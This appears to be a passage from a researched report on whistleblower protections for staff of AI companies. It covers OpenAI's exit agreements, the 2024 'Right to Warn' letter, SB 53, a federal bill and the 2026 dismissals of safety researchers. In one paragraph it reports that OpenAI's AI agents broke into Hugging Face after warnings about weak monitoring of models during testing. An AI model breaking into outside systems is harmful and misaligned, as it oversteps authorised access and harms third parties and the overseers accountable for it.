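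Former employees could also have reasons other than money to stay quiet. Barnes had sold all her equity the year before and could not recall financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She wrote that signing probably did have some effect on her, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her agreements, so that they would trust her with confidential information. A person with that motive may stay quiet even if she is sure that no arbitrator would enforce the clause. Barnes also noted that, even without a contract, a company can become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

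Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had been under one of the agreements, thought that people in policy and safety jobs had good reason to avoid attacking AI companies anyway, because doing so could make them seem partisan. He may be right about many of them. Other commenters answered that outsiders could not tell professional restraint from a contractual duty, and that people in positions of public trust should have disclosed the agreement.

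Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* discussed whether lawyers should publish a free analysis of the contracts. One hoped that a strong public case against enforceability would make former employees more willing to speak. Another objected that former employees could afford their own lawyers, which is true, but a lawyer's private opinion reassures only the client who paid for it. An arbitrator is unlikely ever to rule on the standard clause now that OpenAI has withdrawn it, and arbitrators' decisions are usually private anyway.

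## Whether staff of AI companies need a legal right to warn

OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement clauses in May 2024, but their confidentiality obligations still barred them from revealing what they had learned on the job. On 4 June, less than two weeks later, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to let staff disclose some of this information.

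Thirteen people signed the letter. TIME counted eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three of the best-known AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

### What the signatories wanted

Their first request, which arose directly from the dispute over the exit agreements, was that a company should not make or enforce any agreement that prohibits risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would stop a company from excluding critics from tender offers as well as from cancelling their units.

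The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They asked companies to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. Most contentiously, they asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

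In the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies argued that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments about them, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They added that ordinary whistleblower law does not help employees much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

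Suppose a researcher learns that her company has cut safety testing of a new model from six weeks to one in order to meet a launch date. If no law requires the testing, California's general whistleblower statute would probably not cover her, because it protects workers who reasonably believe that someone has broken the law.

Jacob Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published set of commitments on how the company would test models for dangerous capabilities. He wrote that an employee who found OpenAI breaking those commitments could turn only to the company itself.

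### The case against

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He believed it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential material on their own judgement, and that such disclosures could themselves be dangerous. An AI company's secrets include training methods and security arrangements that a hostile government would want.

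He also worried about trust. He wrote that AI companies had let staff talk openly about catastrophe as long as nobody leaked, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to go public.

"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for. They accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, where one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But under their proposal employees would often decide for themselves whether the process had failed, and a mistaken disclosure cannot be taken back, so Achiam's objection is strong on this point. Amanda Askell of Anthropic responded to the concern about trust by saying that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch. That is one person's experience at a different company, but it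 suggests that damage to trust is avoidable.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The signatories would answer that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic, said he had nothing in particular to warn about at either company. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust.

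OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee that included board members. These channels help when managers do not know what their safety staff know, but much less when managers already know and have decided to go ahead.

In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about a warning from two OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Relying on a New York Times report, the lawmakers wrote that the employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing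 AI models. If the report is right, the warning reached executives internally and the company still did not act on it.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to the authorities. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

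The complaint contained four main allegations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The general release that OpenAI gave departing employees in 2024 supports some of the whistleblowers' allegations but weakens the one about consent. Clause 12 requires leavers to get the chief operating officer's permission before disclosing confidential information. Clause 5 should override that requirement when they deal with government agencies, because it says that "nothing herein" prevents them from giving information to any state or federal agency or taking part in its investigations. But "herein" refers only to the release, and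 the whistleblowers were also complaining about employment agreements.

Clause 14 banned disparagement without mentioning the SEC, so departing employees had to look nine clauses earlier to find their protection. The clause also required them to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly if a court or agency ordered them to disclose something, which could deter anyone who hoped to cooperate quietly.

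The strongest allegation is that the agreement made employees give up whistleblower awards. Clause 5 lets a departing employee talk to agencies but makes her waive "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues claims on her behalf. The SEC pays successful whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in larger cases, so a tip that led to a $10 million penalty could earn $1 million to $3 million. OpenAI could argue that such an award is not a recovery on the employee's behalf, since the SEC brings its cases for the public. A lawyer might accept that reading, but an employee with seven days to sign would more likely conclude that she was giving up the award. In September 2023 the SEC had fined another privately held company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over separation agreements that allowed employees to report but made them waive awards.

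Under clause 6, departing employees also gave up any existing claims for "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)", except those that cannot legally be waived. An employee OpenAI had punished for an earlier report might therefore have given up the right to sue to keep their units.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC is not known to have acted on the agreements. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, the effect would have been narrow, because the SEC's rule protects reports of securities violations, and a dangerous model does not usually involve one.

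### What Congress asked and what OpenAI published

On 22 July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to OpenAI to ask about its safety commitments and its treatment of departing staff. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblower law, asked the company for its employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how staff were using OpenAI's safety hotline and what the company did with their reports.

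These letters carried no penalty for a vague answer and led to no formal finding against OpenAI. A Senate subcommittee did hear that September from William Saunders, who had signed the open letter.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, lets staff report concerns to managers, to the legal and HR teams, or anonymously through the company's Integrity Line. It forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, and staff remain free to go to government agencies. The policy came four months after the open letter and meets part of the letter's request for an anonymous process. It gives staff no comparable right to take confidential concerns to independent experts or, as a last resort, to the public.

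### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from disclosing specified dangers, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so.

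The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a product engineer who finds the same problem may not. Protected employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticised SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only where the risk is "catastrophic" (more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage). That threshold is hard to meet for someone who has seen one worrying test result. But the law also protects employees who report that the developer has violated SB 53, which may matter more in practice. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee in the position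 Hilton described, who sees her company breaking its published commitments, can now report a violation of law.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 with Schatz and four other senators from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors in every state. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin pointed out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, only that they had acted in good faith.

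Under the bill text from U.S. Congress, staff could go to a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement or any member of Congress. Employers could not retaliate through the terms of employment "or post-employment". The post-employment wording would probably have covered a threat against a former employee's vested units if she had made a protected report. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, workers could not sign these rights away, and employers could not force such disputes into arbitration the way OpenAI's 2024 release did.

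| | Open letter of June 2024 | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could speak** | Current and former employees | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **About what** | Risk-related concerns | Catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Substantial and specific danger; security lapses; violations of federal law |
| **To whom** | The board, regulators, independent experts, the public | State attorney general, federal authorities, people inside the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people inside the company |
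| **Contracts** | No ban on risk-related criticism | No contract may block a protected disclosure | No waiver of the bill's rights; no forced arbitration |
| **Status** | A request to companies | In force since January 2026 | Not law as of mid-October 2026 |

The Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and a year later the legislative tracker BillTrack50 still listed that as the last action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. By 15 October the full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had done so, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate had also been reluctant to speed up AI legislation in September,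 when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have settled the dispute of May 2024. Both protect reports to officials and within the company, and OpenAI's release already allowed departing employees to talk to agencies. Neither covers writing a newspaper article, which is closer to what Kokotajlo risked his equity to stay free to do.

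AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, wants to close part of that gap. It proposes that the federal bill bar employers from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports, much as the SEC's rule does. AIWI's version would also protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This resembles the open letter's most contentious request, except that a court could review whether the employee had met the conditions. The European Union has had a similar test since 2019 for breaches of many of its laws. Court review would not remove Achiam's objection, because a court could rule only after the confidential information had been disclosed.

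It is uncertain how much of this legislation the exit agreement caused. Its connection to the federal bill is fairly direct. Sayidali and colleagues open their argument for a federal law with Kokotajlo's choice, and Grassley had asked for OpenAI's agreements nine months before he introduced his bill. The agreement's link to SB 53 is looser, because the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, was working on AI safety legislation before Vox first reported on the exit papers.

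### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate independently. Wang was a program manager.

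According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI at first said that the three dismissed employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter denying that they had leaked concerns about a new model to the press or acted improperly in their dealings with METR. They warned that such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

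Each also described the reason OpenAI gave. Korbak said the company told him only orally that it was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared its intellectual property. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She wrote that she had received the access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

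OpenAI denied retaliating. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each researcher had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

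Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of passing model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin identified the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had joined METR's investigation. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with him.

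Disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side. Both leakers and people who are careful about privacy use them, and they erase the record that could have cleared the researchers. OpenAI did have reason to worry about security, since the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers, whom the authorities accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes a post by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation. Bullock withheld judgement on the firings. He wrote that whistleblower law in California generally protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would protect sharing information with an outside safety organisation, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one.

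SB 53 and the federal bill both fit his description, since neither includes groups like METR or Redwood among those an employee may tell. The open letter's signatories had asked for such a recipient, but they would have had trouble defending the conduct OpenAI alleged, because they also wanted staff to protect trade secrets, and model designs are an obvious example.

If the researchers' account is right, they might have a different kind of claim under SB 53, which protects safety staff who raise catastrophic risks inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The three researchers would first have to identify a specific report that qualifies. Arguing in general for more outside scrutiny would probably not be enough.

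That burden matters because motives are hard to establish from outside. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denied the accusation. Without access to internal records, nobody else can tell which account is true, including other employees deciding whether to speak up.

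On 29 October the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI has not published any answer. Neither the company nor the researchers have disclosed the terms of their departure, including whether OpenAI asked them to sign anything.
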